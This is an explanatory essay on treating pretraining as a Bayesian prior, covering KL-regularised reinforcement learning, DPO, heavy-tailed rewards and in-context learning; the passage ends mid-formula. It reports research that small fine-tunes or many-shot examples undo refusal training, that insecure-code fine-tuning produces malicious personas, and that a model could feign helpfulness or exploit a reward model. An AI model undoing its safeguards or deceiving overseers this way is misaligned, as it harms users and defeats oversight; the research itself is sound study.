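# Pretraining as a strong prior that small post-training datasets struggle to override

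## What does it mean to call pretraining a prior?

Developers first train a large language model to predict text from an enormous general collection of documents, a stage called pretraining. They then train it on far less data to act as a helpful assistant that refuses dangerous requests. A little further training can often bring back the behaviour this second stage was meant to remove. One explanation, borrowed from Bayesian statistics, treats pretraining as a prior, the belief someone holds before looking at the evidence, and the second stage as an update on a small amount of evidence. If the prior is strong and the evidence is thin, a little training in the other direction may cancel the update.

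### The training stages

Pretraining is the first and largest stage of training. The network receives a stretch of text from a book, news article, program or web forum and predicts the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. An algorithm then adjusts the network's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, to make the real continuation more probable. The resulting network is called a base model. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, an essay from the AI company Anthropic, point out that a base model can already serve as a rudimentary assistant. A developer formats the input as a dialogue between a user and an "Assistant", and the model continues the Assistant's lines as it would continue any other document.

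Many developers follow this with midtraining, a late stage of base-model training in which the model still learns to predict text, but from a smaller, more carefully selected mix of documents.

Post-training is everything after that. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model trains on example prompts with suitable responses. The loss, the quantity that training minimises, is the same as before, and only the data differ. *Language Models Resist Alignment* (Ji, Wang and colleagues, 2024) writes it in both stages as the average of −log p(text | what precedes it). Preference optimisation uses pairs of responses to the same prompt and makes the better response more probable relative to the worse. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own responses, and training makes the high-scoring ones more probable. The score, or reward, can come from a second model that predicts which of two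 texts a person would prefer. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) explains that developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model because, without it, the best strategy is to produce the few highest-scoring texts over and over.

The stages differ greatly in size. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, documented a complete pipeline for a model with 6.9 billion weights:

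| Stage | Training data |
|---|---|
| Pretraining | 500 billion tokens of general web text |
| Midtraining | 50 billion tokens: long documents, other high-quality text, some multiple-choice questions |
| SFT | 2.15 million conversations, 150,000 of them on safety; about 4 billion tokens over two passes |
| Preference optimisation | 270,000 pairs of responses, 26,000 of them on safety |

The model thus trained on nearly 140 times as much text before SFT as during it. Safety examples made up 7% of the conversations, so if they were of average length, the model trained on roughly two thousand times as much general text as safety text.

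This is a small research model, and its pipeline had no reinforcement learning. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026) puts pretraining in general at trillions of tokens. Anthropic's *The persona selection model*, a short summary of the essay by Marks and colleagues, reports that post-training grew substantially during 2025 and predicts further growth. The gap is therefore large, but the ratio isn't fixed.

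### Bayes' rule and log-odds

Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis H after someone has observed data D:

P(H | D) = P(D | H) × P(H) / P(D)

P(H) is the prior. P(D | H) is the likelihood, which measures how well the hypothesis predicts the data, and P(H | D) is the posterior. When two hypotheses compete, it is easier to work with the ratio of their probabilities, because P(D) cancels. Taking logarithms then turns the multiplication into a sum:

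log-odds after = log-odds before + log [P(D | H₁) / P(D | H₂)]

Each independent piece of evidence adds a term of its own.

Suppose the assistant could be either a careful character, which refuses 90% of dangerous requests, or an obliging one, which refuses 30%, and that the prior odds are 1,000 to 1 against the careful character, or −6.9 in natural logarithms. A training example in which the assistant refuses a dangerous request is three times as probable if the character is careful, so it adds log 3, or 1.1, to the log odds. After six such examples, the obliging character is still slightly more probable. After ten, the log odds are +4.1, or about 59 to 1 in favour of the careful character, and the training appears to have worked.

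If we add three examples in which the assistant complies with a dangerous request, the odds turn against the careful character again. The careful character complies 10% of the time and the obliging one 70%, so each example subtracts log 7, or 1.9. The total drops to −1.8, which makes the odds almost 6 to 1 in favour of the obliging character. If the two had started with equal odds, the same thirteen examples would have favoured the careful character by about 172 to 1. The prior is a fixed term in the sum, so enough refusals would outweigh it, but the margin after ten refusals was so small that three contrary examples erased it.

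If both hypotheses predict a piece of evidence equally well, it adds log 1, or zero, to the log odds, so no amount of such evidence changes the odds.

### A prior over what?

The prior in the example was over characters, but researchers who call pretraining a prior use the word for at least three different things.

In one sense, the prior is a distribution over outputs. A base model assigns a probability to every possible text, and Korbak and colleagues treat this distribution as the prior. The reward serves as the evidence, and the ideal posterior multiplies each text's original probability by a factor that grows with its reward. An advantage of this reading is that it involves no hidden beliefs, only probabilities that anyone with access to the model can compute.

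The prior can also be a distribution over hidden hypotheses, such as tasks or characters, that would explain the text. Xie and Liang (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, used this idea to explain how a model can learn a task from a few examples in its prompt, with no change to its weights. They argued that a model must infer the concept behind a document to continue it coherently, and that it can do the same with a list of examples. They proved that this works when the pretraining documents come from a mixture of hidden Markov models, which are simple random processes with unobserved states. Small networks trained on synthetic data of this kind did learn from their prompts. *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025) also treats concepts as coming from pretraining and the prompt as evidence about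 which of them applies.

Marks and colleagues extend this reading from prompts to post-training. The hidden hypotheses are personas, the characters that a model can simulate because such characters appear in its training text. *The persona selection model* formally states that pretraining yields a distribution over personas and that every post-training example is evidence about the Assistant. An example that pairs input x with output y adds weight to hypotheses under which the Assistant would answer x with y, and takes weight from hypotheses that predict the opposite. This would explain why models fine-tuned to write insecure code in reply to ordinary requests sometimes go on to express a desire to harm people. Someone who slips vulnerabilities into code is more likely than average to be malicious, so the examples are evidence of malice. When the prompt openly asks for insecure code, the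 same output is not evidence of malice, and the wider change does not appear. Marks and colleagues leave open how much of an assistant's behaviour its persona explains.

Tice and colleagues use the related term "alignment prior" for the distribution over aligned and misaligned behaviour that a base model draws on when prompted to act as a particular persona, such as an AI assistant. They measure it through the model's answers, so it falls somewhere between a prior over outputs and a prior over characters.

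The remaining candidate is a distribution over the network's weights, which is the usual meaning in Bayesian deep learning. Every possible setting of the weights has a probability, and training data make some settings more credible than others. In *Pre-Train Your Loss*, Shwartz-Ziv, Goldblum and colleagues (2022) built such a prior for image-recognition networks by fitting a bell-shaped distribution around the pretrained weights, then used it for a new task. It worked well only after they widened it, because more pretraining data make the distribution narrower around the best weights for the old task, which may not be the best for the new one.

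Ordinary fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights and minimises the loss on the new data, with no explicit term for a prior. Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues observe that a good enough optimiser should reach the same solution from any starting point, apart from ties between equally good solutions. If pretraining acts as a prior over weights in ordinary fine-tuning, it does so implicitly, perhaps because training stops early or takes small steps.

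The choice of meaning matters most for arguments about scale. A prior over weights narrows as data accumulate, whatever the data are about. But the odds between a careful and an obliging assistant depend on what the documents imply about assistants, so another trillion tokens of recipes and source code might barely change them. An argument that draws conclusions about the assistant's character from the volume of pretraining data therefore also needs to show how those data affect the odds.

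People do confuse these meanings of "prior". In one online exchange about training data and alignment, a participant described training as a chain of updates. The randomly initialised network is the prior for pretraining, the base model is the resulting posterior and the prior for post-training, and the chat model is the final posterior. On this view, if one hypothesis starts out three times as likely as another and both predict all the training data equally well, it will still be three times as likely at the end. The participant was worried about an AI that behaves exactly like an aligned one until it meets a situation that training never covers. The other side was thinking of the characters in a base model, whose proportions do depend on the documents, and thought that stories of AI systems repeatedly passing up chances to misbehave would gradually make an AI that only appears aligned less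 likely. It emerged only later that the two had different priors in mind. The first participant also granted that the conclusions fail to the extent that training is not Bayesian learning.

Even for a perfect Bayesian, updating in steps is equivalent to updating on all the data at once only if all the data come from the same distribution, as Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues note. Web pages and assistant conversations clearly come from different distributions.

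### The thesis and the observation behind it

The strongest version of the thesis is that pretraining uses so much more data than alignment training that it determines what the model tends to do, and alignment training only shifts that tendency. On this view, any later disturbance, even one unrelated to safety, moves the model back towards its pretraining distribution, because most of the evidence comes from pretraining. More pretraining with the same amount of alignment data would therefore increase the imbalance and make alignment easier to undo. Ji and colleagues come closest to asserting all of this. They attribute the tendency to revert, which they call elasticity, to the difference in data volume. Tice and colleagues say more cautiously that tendencies from early in training "may be difficult to overwrite".

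Small datasets can also produce an aligned assistant, which is awkward for the thesis that they struggle to override pretraining. *Continually self-improving AI* cites the "Superficial Alignment Hypothesis", which holds that 1,000 examples are enough to align a model with its users' preferences because the core capability is already there after pretraining. In log-odds terms, a thousand examples can overturn a prior only if it started fairly close to even or if each example carried a lot of weight. The size of the pretraining corpus does not determine which of these is true.

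The thesis was prompted by evidence, reviewed in *Beyond Safe Data* (2026), that as few as ten adversarial examples can make an aligned model comply with harmful requests. Harmless data can have the same effect. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (Guo, Chen et al., 2026) fine-tuned two aligned models on 100 examples from Alpaca, a general instruction-following dataset, and tested them on a benchmark of harmful requests. The share of unsafe answers rose from 6.2% to 75.4% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 7.3% to 63.6% for Qwen2.5-7B. Extra safety training on about 10,000 examples lowered the starting rates to zero, but fine-tuning on the same 100 Alpaca examples then raised them to 59.6% and 67.5%, respectively.

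These numbers fit the Bayesian account less neatly than they seem to. A careful character and an obliging one would both answer a harmless question, so a hundred such answers are weak evidence of which one the assistant is. When Guo and colleagues used the same 100 examples with LoRA, a technique that freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added ones, unsafe answers stayed at 2.4% and 4.5%. The evidence was the same, so it cannot alone explain the difference. Full fine-tuning also lowered the Llama model's score on a test of general knowledge by almost 14 points, which suggests that it disrupted the model broadly. Ten safety examples then brought unsafe answers back to zero, so the model moved towards refusal as easily as away from it.

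The damage also doesn't always last. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned four small models with LoRA on five harmless datasets. Safety generally fell during the first one or two passes through the data and then improved. By the fifth pass, both 8-billion-weight models were about as safe as at the start, and only the smallest model, with 1 billion weights, had become more harmful on average. Some of the apparent harm was a measurement error, because some models trained on multiple-choice questions answered dangerous requests with a single letter, and the automated judge marked many of these replies as unsafe. Small later fine-tunes often weaken safety training, but how much depends on the model, the data, the method and the judge.

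Two questions remain. The first is whether alignment becomes easier to undo with larger models and longer pretraining, as the strong thesis predicts. The second is what could counter the effect. Pretraining on different documents might make the prior itself favour an aligned assistant, or another form of post-training might be harder for later updates to reverse.

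## In what sense is reinforcement learning with a KL penalty a Bayesian update?

If the prior is a distribution over outputs, one common form of post-training has a Bayesian posterior as its exact optimum. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, the model earns a reward for each response and pays a penalty for moving away from the starting model. For a given prompt, let π₀(x) be the probability that the starting model gives response x, π(x) the probability that the model in training gives it, and r(x) the reward. Training tries to maximise

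J(π) = (average of r(x) under π) − β × KL(π ‖ π₀)

KL(π ‖ π₀) is the sum over all responses of π(x) ln[π(x)/π₀(x)]. This is the average increase in log probability from π₀ to π, over responses sampled from the trained model π. It is zero only if the two distributions are identical. The penalty subtracts β units of reward for each nat of divergence.

### Why reward alone leads to collapse

A model trained without the penalty earns the most reward by always giving its highest-scoring response, because giving any probability to a lower-scoring one reduces the average reward. Korbak and colleagues call this distribution collapse. They stress that it would happen even if the reward captured human preferences perfectly and training explored every possible text. They cite cases from translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which maximising reward made a model's text less fluent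 and less varied.

Many rewards are either 1 or 0, for instance when a program checks whether the answer to a maths problem is correct. Dymetman (2026) points out in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* that every distribution over correct answers then has the same average reward of 1, so a model that repeats one correct answer scores as well as one that keeps all its original variety. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also traces this loss of variety to the objective of maximising average reward. It describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning, and proposes instead dividing each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that common outcomes receive less reward.

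### Deriving the posterior

Korbak and colleagues prove the result in an appendix, and Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, write it out for prompts and responses. First, put both terms of the objective under one sum:

J(π) = Σ π(x) { r(x) − β ln[π(x)/π₀(x)] }

Then take out a factor of −β and move the reward inside the logarithm:

J(π) = −β Σ π(x) ln{ π(x) / [π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β)] }

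The expression in square brackets is nearly a probability distribution, but it doesn't add up to 1. Dividing it by its total, Z = Σ π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β), gives

π*(x) = π₀(x) exp(r(x)/β) / Z

and the objective becomes

J(π) = β ln Z − β KL(π ‖ π*)

The first term doesn't depend on π. The divergence in the second term is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* maximizes J, and any change to the model that raises J lowers its divergence from π*. If no setting of the network's weights reproduces π* exactly, the best available model is the one with the smallest divergence from it.

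The formula has the same form as Bayes' rule, with π₀ as the prior, exp(r(x)/β) as the likelihood and Z in the place of P(D). Korbak and colleagues treat the likelihood as an actual probability. Suppose r(x) is the logarithm of the probability that text x is inoffensive. Then exp(r(x)) is that probability, and with β = 1, π* is the distribution of the starting model's text given that the text is inoffensive. This requires rewards that never exceed zero, but any reward with a maximum can be shifted to meet this condition, because subtracting a constant from every reward leaves π* unchanged. Nobody can compute Z directly, since it is a sum over every possible response. Training avoids computing it by adjusting a network until it approximates the posterior, a method called variational inference.

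For two responses a and b, Z cancels:

ln[π*(a)/π*(b)] = ln[π₀(a)/π₀(b)] + [r(a) − r(b)]/β

This is the log-odds sum from the first section, with the reward gap divided by β in place of the log likelihood ratio. If two responses earn the same reward, their relative odds are the same as in the starting model. The optimal policy therefore keeps the prior's tendencies in everything the reward doesn't measure.

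### A worked example

Suppose the desired response, say a refusal, earns a reward of 1 and the alternative earns 0, with β = 0.2. The update adds 1/0.2 = 5 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by e⁵, or about 148. If the starting model refuses 5% of the time, its odds of refusing are 1 to 19. The update raises them to about 7.8 to 1, a probability of 89%. If it refuses only 0.1% of the time, the same update reaches only 13%. Other values of β give very different results:

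| β | Odds multiplied by | From 5% | From 0.1% | From one in a million |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.7 | 12.5% | 0.27% | 0.0003% |
| 0.2 | 148 | 89% | 13% | 0.015% |
| 0.1 | 22,000 | 99.9% | 96% | 2.2% |
| 0.05 | 485 million | over 99.9% | over 99.9% | 99.8% |

The prior matters a great deal in the second row and hardly at all in the last.

Dymetman proves that, of all the distributions that always refuse, the closest to the starting model is the starting model with every other response removed and the remaining probabilities scaled up to sum to 1. If refusals had a total probability of p, each one becomes 1/p times as probable. The KL divergence from the starting model is the average logarithm of this ratio, which is the same for every refusal, so it is exactly ln(1/p). That is 3.0 nats for a prior of 5%, 6.9 for 0.1% and 13.8 for one in a million. Each thousandfold drop in the prior adds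 only 6.9 nats.

This explains why the model in the example stops at 13%. Always refusing would incur a KL penalty of 0.2 × 6.9 = 1.38, which exceeds the maximum reward of 1. With a prior of 5%, the penalty would be only 0.6, so always refusing would score better than leaving the model unchanged, though slightly worse than the optimum of 89%.

ln(1/p) is the minimum cost. If a model also narrows its refusals down to a single sentence, it pays for the probability of that sentence, which might be one in a billion and cost 20.7 nats. The penalty thus discourages collapse, because keeping the original variety of refusals is cheaper. As β approaches zero, π* approaches the starting model with the unwanted responses removed, and not a model that repeats itself.

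### What the formula leaves out

The formula for the posterior doesn't include the number of pretraining tokens. If two starting models give the same probabilities, they have the same posterior, even if one was trained on one trillion tokens and the other on twenty trillion. More pretraining matters only if it changes π₀, and it could as easily make refusals more probable as less.

The developer also chooses β, and so decides how far the reward can move the model, whereas in ordinary Bayesian inference nobody chooses how much weight the evidence gets. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues, 2023) says that a strong penalty gives a modest update, and no penalty gives an infinite one, as if the evidence were absolute truth. With a 1-or-0 reward, a developer can calculate the β needed for a target success rate, as Dymetman shows. A target of 99% refusals needs β ≈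 0.13 if the prior is 5%, and β ≈ 0.087 if it is 0.1%, so a fiftyfold difference in the prior requires only a moderate change in β.

The evidence in this update is an exponentiated reward, not a set of observations. In the example, the reward counts as evidence that is 148 times as probable under a refusal, but that number only reflects the choice of β. Hubinger and colleagues suggest tying the reward to a real probability by having a person estimate how likely a response is to have some property, then using the logarithm of that estimate as the reward. Even then, evidence doesn't accumulate as it did with the refusals in the first section. Generating a million responses in training instead of a thousand brings the model closer to the same π*, but doesn't move π* further from the prior.

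A response with zero prior probability also has zero posterior probability, whatever its reward. Language models normally give every sequence some probability, but very small probabilities cause much the same problem. Reinforcement learning learns from responses the model generates, and the model will almost never generate a response with a probability of one in a billion, so that response will almost never be rewarded. *SAGE* (2026) similarly argues that in reasoning problems, because the update multiplies the starting distribution, it sharpens what is already probable and keeps exploration within the range of those probable responses.

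The prior π₀ in the formula is usually a model that has already been through SFT rather than the base model, so it reflects both pretraining and the SFT data. Rafailov and colleagues describe this standard practice. The result doesn't cover the SFT step itself, which has no KL penalty. Korbak and colleagues note that supervised training instead minimises a divergence measured from the training data to the model. In his doctoral thesis, *Aligning language models with human preferences* (2024), Korbak treats reinforcement learning from human feedback as one special case of matching a model to a target distribution.

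Finally, the formula applies to one prompt at a time. In the formula, a reward for refusing one dangerous request adds nothing to the log-odds of refusing another. The trained model may still refuse other requests because the same weights produce all its answers, but the theorem doesn't describe how this transfer works. The persona reading is meant to explain it, but puts the prior over characters instead of outputs.

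### Direct preference optimisation

The same formula underlies direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference optimisation that Rafailov and colleagues introduced to avoid both a separate reward model and reinforcement learning. They solve the formula for the reward:

r(x) = β ln[π*(x)/π₀(x)] + β ln Z

The reward of a response is thus β times the logarithm of how much more probable it has become, plus a constant for each prompt. They combine this with the Bradley–Terry model of human choice, under which the log-odds that a person prefers response a to response b equal r(a) − r(b). The unknown Z cancels in the subtraction. For each pair, the loss is then

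−ln σ( β ln[π(a)/π₀(a)] − β ln[π(b)/π₀(b)] )

where a is the preferred response and σ is the logistic function, which turns log-odds into a probability. Every quantity in this loss is easy to compute, so developers can train the model directly on a fixed set of comparisons. The training step makes a more probable and b less so, and it is larger for pairs that the model still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that a version without this weighting could make the model's text degenerate.

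If the Bradley–Terry model is right and training reaches the optimum, DPO arrives at the same posterior as KL-regularised reinforcement learning, and we can calculate how far a preference moves the prior. Suppose 90% of people prefer response *a* to response *b*, or odds of 9 to 1. At the optimum, the model's odds of producing *a* rather than *b* are multiplied by 9^(1/β). Rafailov and colleagues used β = 0.5 for summarisation, which gives a factor of 81, and 0.1 by default, which gives about 3.5 billion. At the default setting, a clear human preference would overwhelm almost any prior under which *a* still had a realistic chance.

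Collecting more comparisons makes the estimate of 90% more accurate but doesn't increase this factor, whereas a Bayesian who treated each comparison as separate evidence that a is the right answer would become more certain with every one. The exception is when everyone agrees, because the loss then keeps falling however wide the gap between the two responses becomes. In that case the prior sets no limit on how far the model moves, and the developer has to stop training in time.

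### How well the account fits real training

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary. The Bayesian view gives little guidance on how to choose settings such as β. It also takes the reward as given, although a reward model only approximates what people want, and people disagree. In the studies Korbak and colleagues cite, pairs of annotators agreed on which text was better only 68% to 72% of the time.

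They also concede that their account does not explain why, as Bai and colleagues observed in 2022, the average reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the divergence from the starting model. The formula implies this relationship if the starting model's rewards are normally distributed and the model passes through the posteriors for smaller and smaller β as it trains. But the theorem only describes where training ends, so it gives no reason to expect the model to follow that path.

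A real network may also fail to reach the posterior. Dymetman illustrates this with five possible responses, three of them correct. One candidate model is correct 93% of the time and keeps nearly the right balance among the correct answers. Another is correct 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on a single answer. Once β falls below about 0.06, the second model scores better on the objective, although it is much further from the ideal distribution. If a network can't reach the ideal distribution, lowering β can therefore bring back the collapse that the penalty was meant to prevent. Some developers of reasoning models omit the penalty, in which case the theorem doesn't apply.

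Hubinger and colleagues think it plausible but uncertain that reinforcement learning from human feedback yields the starting model conditioned on some evidence. Training might instead turn the model into an agent that pursues reward, perhaps deceptively. They also doubt that the formal result strictly holds when developers stop training at a chosen divergence instead of using an explicit penalty. The difference may be small in practice. They cite experiments by Gao and colleagues in which an explicit penalty raised the measured reward at a given divergence but not the true reward.

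They raise another problem that would remain even if the Bayesian account were correct. An AI pretending to be helpful would earn the same reward for helpful answers as a very helpful one, so the reward can't shift the odds between them.

### When the reward has heavy tails

The penalty is mainly meant to limit the damage from errors in the reward. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that it can fail. They split the measured reward into true usefulness plus an error, and ask how often the starting model's responses have an extremely high reward. The probability of exceeding a given value shrinks at least exponentially as that value grows in a light-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution, but more slowly than any exponential in a heavy-tailed one.

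When rewards are heavy-tailed, a model can reach an arbitrarily high average reward with almost no KL divergence from the starting model. Suppose the starting model's average reward is about zero and its chance of a reward above t is 1/t³. Training a model to exceed a reward of 1,000 in 1% of its responses raises the average by about 10 or more and requires a divergence of about 0.15 nats. If the model instead exceeds 1,000,000 in one of every 100,000 responses, the average rises by at least as much, with a divergence of about 0.0003 nats. With a light tail, where the chance of exceeding t is e⁻ᵗ, the same gain requires about 10 nats in both cases.

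If the extreme rewards come from errors, the measured reward can grow without limit while the model becomes no more useful than it was at the start. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The Bayesian formula also fails, because a heavy-tailed reward makes Z infinite for every β, so there is no posterior for training to approach.

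The theorem shows that such models exist, but not that training will find them. Kwa and colleagues think it more likely that both reward and divergence would grow, which might leave room for real improvement. They also scored thousands of texts with two open reward models, and the scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for token sequences with unusually high reward found only small gains, on text to which the starting model assigned almost no probability. Using the best of these sequences 1% of the time would increase divergence by 13.35 nats and average reward by less than 0.03.

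They prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of true usefulness, and usefulness is light-tailed but has no upper limit, usefulness grows without limit as β approaches zero. But they expect real errors to depend on usefulness, and conclude that the KL penalty alone can't explain why reinforcement learning from human feedback works as well as it does. A bounded reward rules out the catastrophic case, because no response can then gain more than a fixed factor in probability. But bounded rewards suit some tasks poorly. For example, they would give a trading agent no incentive to avoid very large losses.

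A later reply, *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026), replaces KL with Rényi divergence, which is much larger than KL when a few responses become vastly more probable. It proves that, for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards, limiting this divergence also limits the rise in measured reward. The optimal policy then multiplies the prior by a factor that grows as a power of the reward rather than exponentially. When the limit is tight enough to matter, responses below a certain reward get no probability.

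Zhang and colleagues tested this on a model with 1.5 billion weights, after raising the rewards to powers of up to 10 to make their tails heavier. Under the KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model not used in training rose and then collapsed. Under the Rényi penalty, it rose and levelled off. They found a similar contrast when a model learned to exploit a reward model with nonsensical token sequences. They deliberately created the problem in both experiments, and the theorem limits only the measured reward, so it doesn't guarantee that the model becomes more useful.

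Correcting the reward is another option. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) trained a reward model to avoid overrating unfamiliar responses. The KL penalty greatly improved results with an ordinary reward model but was unnecessary with the pessimistic one.

In *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do*, Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue that if the starting model is a Bayesian predictor of someone trustworthy, a KL constraint doesn't reliably control a sufficiently advanced agent. They support this with a theoretical result and a fine-tuning experiment on a language model, though they thought the systems of 2024 were too weak to show the full failure. Because the penalty is ln(1/p), it strongly deters only behaviour to which the starting model assigns a very low probability.

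## Does fine-tuning change what a model knows, or only which behaviour it favours?

The formula for KL-regularised reinforcement learning covers one prompt at a time, so it can't explain why training on some prompts changes a model's answers to others. A prior over hidden hypotheses can. Suppose a base model holds a mixture of tasks or characters, and the probability of answer y to prompt x is a weighted average over them:

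P(y | x) = Σ P(h | x) × P(y | x, h)

P(h | x) is the weight of hypothesis h once the model has processed the prompt, and P(y | x, h) is the probability of the answer if h were true. Training could change either factor. If it changes only P(h | x), every behaviour in the mixture remains available, and new evidence can bring back one that seems to have disappeared. If it changes P(y | x, h), the model has gained or lost knowledge of how that task or character works.

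The Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, according to which a thousand examples are enough to align a model, is an older, less formal version of the claim that fine-tuning changes only which behaviour a model favours.

### Selecting a hypothesis from examples

Xie and Liang worked out how the weights change when the evidence is a list of examples in a prompt. In their illustration, the list gives people's names and nationalities. The model has read many biographies that give a name, then a nationality, then an occupation, and it has to infer that the hidden concept here is "name, then nationality". After n examples, the weight of a wrong concept θ relative to the right concept θ* has changed by a factor of

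exp(n × r), where r = (1/n) ln [P(examples | θ) / P(examples | θ*)]

This is the log-odds sum again, with r as the average contribution of one example. If r settles at a negative number, the wrong concept's weight shrinks exponentially with the number of examples. With r = −0.5, ten examples make it about 150 times smaller.

The proof requires the examples to separate the concepts by more than the error that the prompt's odd format introduces. The format is odd because the prompt jumps from one person's nationality to another person's name, which real biographies don't do. The right concept must also have a prior above zero in the mixture, so the proof covers only selection among concepts that the model already has.

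*The persona selection model* applies the same idea to post-training, with characters as the hypotheses, but allows that post-training can also add knowledge. For example, no character in the pretraining text knows Anthropic's format for calling external tools, so post-training has to teach it. Post-training still produces a distribution over characters, which the prompt can shift. This would explain why a long series of examples in which an assistant complies with harmful requests can overcome training to refuse. The examples would be overwhelming evidence that this particular assistant complies with everything.

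### A scaling law with a prior in it

Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, turned the mixture account into a formula that they could fit to a model's behaviour. They measured how probable the correct next example becomes as the number of examples in the prompt, n, increases. For an ideal Bayesian who doesn't know which task produced the examples, that probability is

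P(next example | n) = [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn+1) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn+1)] / [ρ₊ P₊^(Kn) + ρ₋ P₋^(Kn)]

ρ₊ is the prior probability of the task that really produced the examples, and ρ₋ is the prior of the alternatives. P₊ is the probability that the right task gives to each example, and P₋ is the probability under the alternatives. K measures how much the model learns from one example, because some examples are longer or more informative than others. The derivation assumes that all the examples are identical, so the formula describes average behaviour and not the response to any particular prompt.

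The formula has separate terms for the two things that training might change, the prior and P₊. As the number of examples grows, the probability approaches P₊ whatever the prior was. Lowering the prior therefore only delays this, whereas lowering P₊ reduces the value that the probability approaches.

Suppose P₊ is 0.8, P₋ is 0.2 and K is 1. Each example multiplies the odds of the right task by four. The task reaches even odds after about 1.6 examples if its prior is 10%, five if it is 0.1%, and ten if it is one in a million. Post-training that makes an unwanted behaviour a thousand times less likely initially would therefore delay its return by only about five examples.

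### Training on five hidden Markov models

Arora and colleagues tested the formula on synthetic text of the kind Xie and Liang had designed, so that they knew the true prior. Five equally likely hidden Markov models generated the documents from a vocabulary of 50 symbols. Arora and colleagues trained small networks on this text, with 1 to 16 layers and 8 million to 114 million weights. Only networks with at least three layers learned from examples in the prompt. The formula's estimates of the priors for the five hidden Markov models were noisy but roughly equal, as they should have been.

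They then ran SFT on text from one of the five sources, using datasets from 1% to 100% of the size of five passes through the pretraining data. Smaller amounts of SFT strongly changed the prior but barely changed the model's knowledge of each source. Past a certain amount of data from the chosen source, the prior moved abruptly to that source. With enough SFT, the probabilities representing knowledge of the other four sources also fell, so fine-tuning didn't always leave knowledge intact.

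DPO changed more. Arora and colleagues trained the networks on pairs of texts, with the one from the favoured source marked as better, and used smaller datasets of 0.1% to 10%. Training lowered the fitted probabilities for every source, including the favoured one. They attribute this drop to a known weakness of DPO, which rewards only the gap between the two texts and can widen it while making both less probable. As training continued, every formula they tried fitted the curves less well. Whether post-training only reweights what a model knows therefore depends on the method and the amount of training.

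### Larger models shifted more slowly

The fitted knowledge of the sources changed after about the same number of SFT examples at every network size, but the prior changed much more slowly in larger networks. If the same were true of commercial models, a fixed amount of safety training would change the prior less in a larger model.

However, this result points to the size of the network, or to how larger networks respond to a given amount of fine-tuning, as the reason a prior is harder to move, rather than to the amount of pretraining data. Arora and colleagues gave every network the same amount of computation, so the 3-layer network made 27 passes through the pretraining data and the 16-layer network made only five. The 16-layer network's prior moved most slowly even though that network had seen the least data, counting repeated passes, which are not the same as new text.

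In other runs, where every network trained for the same number of steps, size appeared to matter more. Arora and colleagues warn that these runs overstate its effect because the smaller networks hadn't finished learning. Their largest network was tiny by commercial standards, and they didn't repeat the SFT experiment on real language models of different sizes.

### Llama before and after post-training

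Arora and colleagues compared one real model, Llama 3.1 8B, before and after post-training, using its base and "Instruct" versions. Their tests included two sets of reasoning questions, three personality questionnaires and a collection of harmful requests. The Instruct version had a lower prior for the unsafe behaviours, but as the prompt included more examples, the posterior for those behaviours eventually approached its maximum in both versions. Post-training had made the behaviours less likely at first without removing the model's ability to infer from context that they were called for.

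Arora and colleagues suggest that developers may still spend too little computation on post-training compared with pretraining. That agrees with the thesis that this imbalance makes alignment shallow, but testing the thesis would require several models with different ratios of post-training to pretraining computation, rather than two versions of one model.

### Other curves fit about as well

A formula can fit a learning curve without describing how the model learns. Arora and colleagues compared their formula with three curves that are not based on Bayesian assumptions. The table gives the average error as a fraction of the average probability, so lower is better.

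| Curve | Synthetic text, whole curve | Synthetic text, predicted from the first 5% | Seven real models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power law | 0.027 | 0.062 | 0.168 |
| Bounded power law | 0.027 | 0.114 | 0.164 |
| Logistic | 0.027 | 0.081 | 0.160 |
| Bayesian | 0.028 | 0.049 | 0.163 |

The Bayesian formula was best only at predicting the rest of a curve from its beginning, and that advantage depended on a simplification that cuts the number of fitted values. The full version, with a separate probability for every pair of sources, had an error of 0.182 on the same test, the worst of all. On the real models, which ranged from 1 billion to 405 billion weights, most of the differences were not statistically significant. Arora and colleagues therefore say that their results are compatible with a Bayesian interpretation but don't prove that language models are Bayesian learners.

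This also weakens the Llama result a little. The measured curves show that unsafe behaviour returns, whichever formula is used, but the conclusion that post-training changed the prior and not the knowledge depends on the Bayesian formula to separate the two.

### The martingale test

A more direct test is whether a model's predictions could come from any mixture of hypotheses. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, looked at data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of one biased coin. By a theorem of the statistician Bruno de Finetti, a model's predictions for such data are equivalent to those of a Bayesian with a prior over hypotheses if and only if the model gives a sequence the same probability in any order.

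Predictions of this kind must have the martingale property:

P(Zₙ₊₁ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ) = P(Zₙ₊ₖ = z | Z₁, …, Zₙ)

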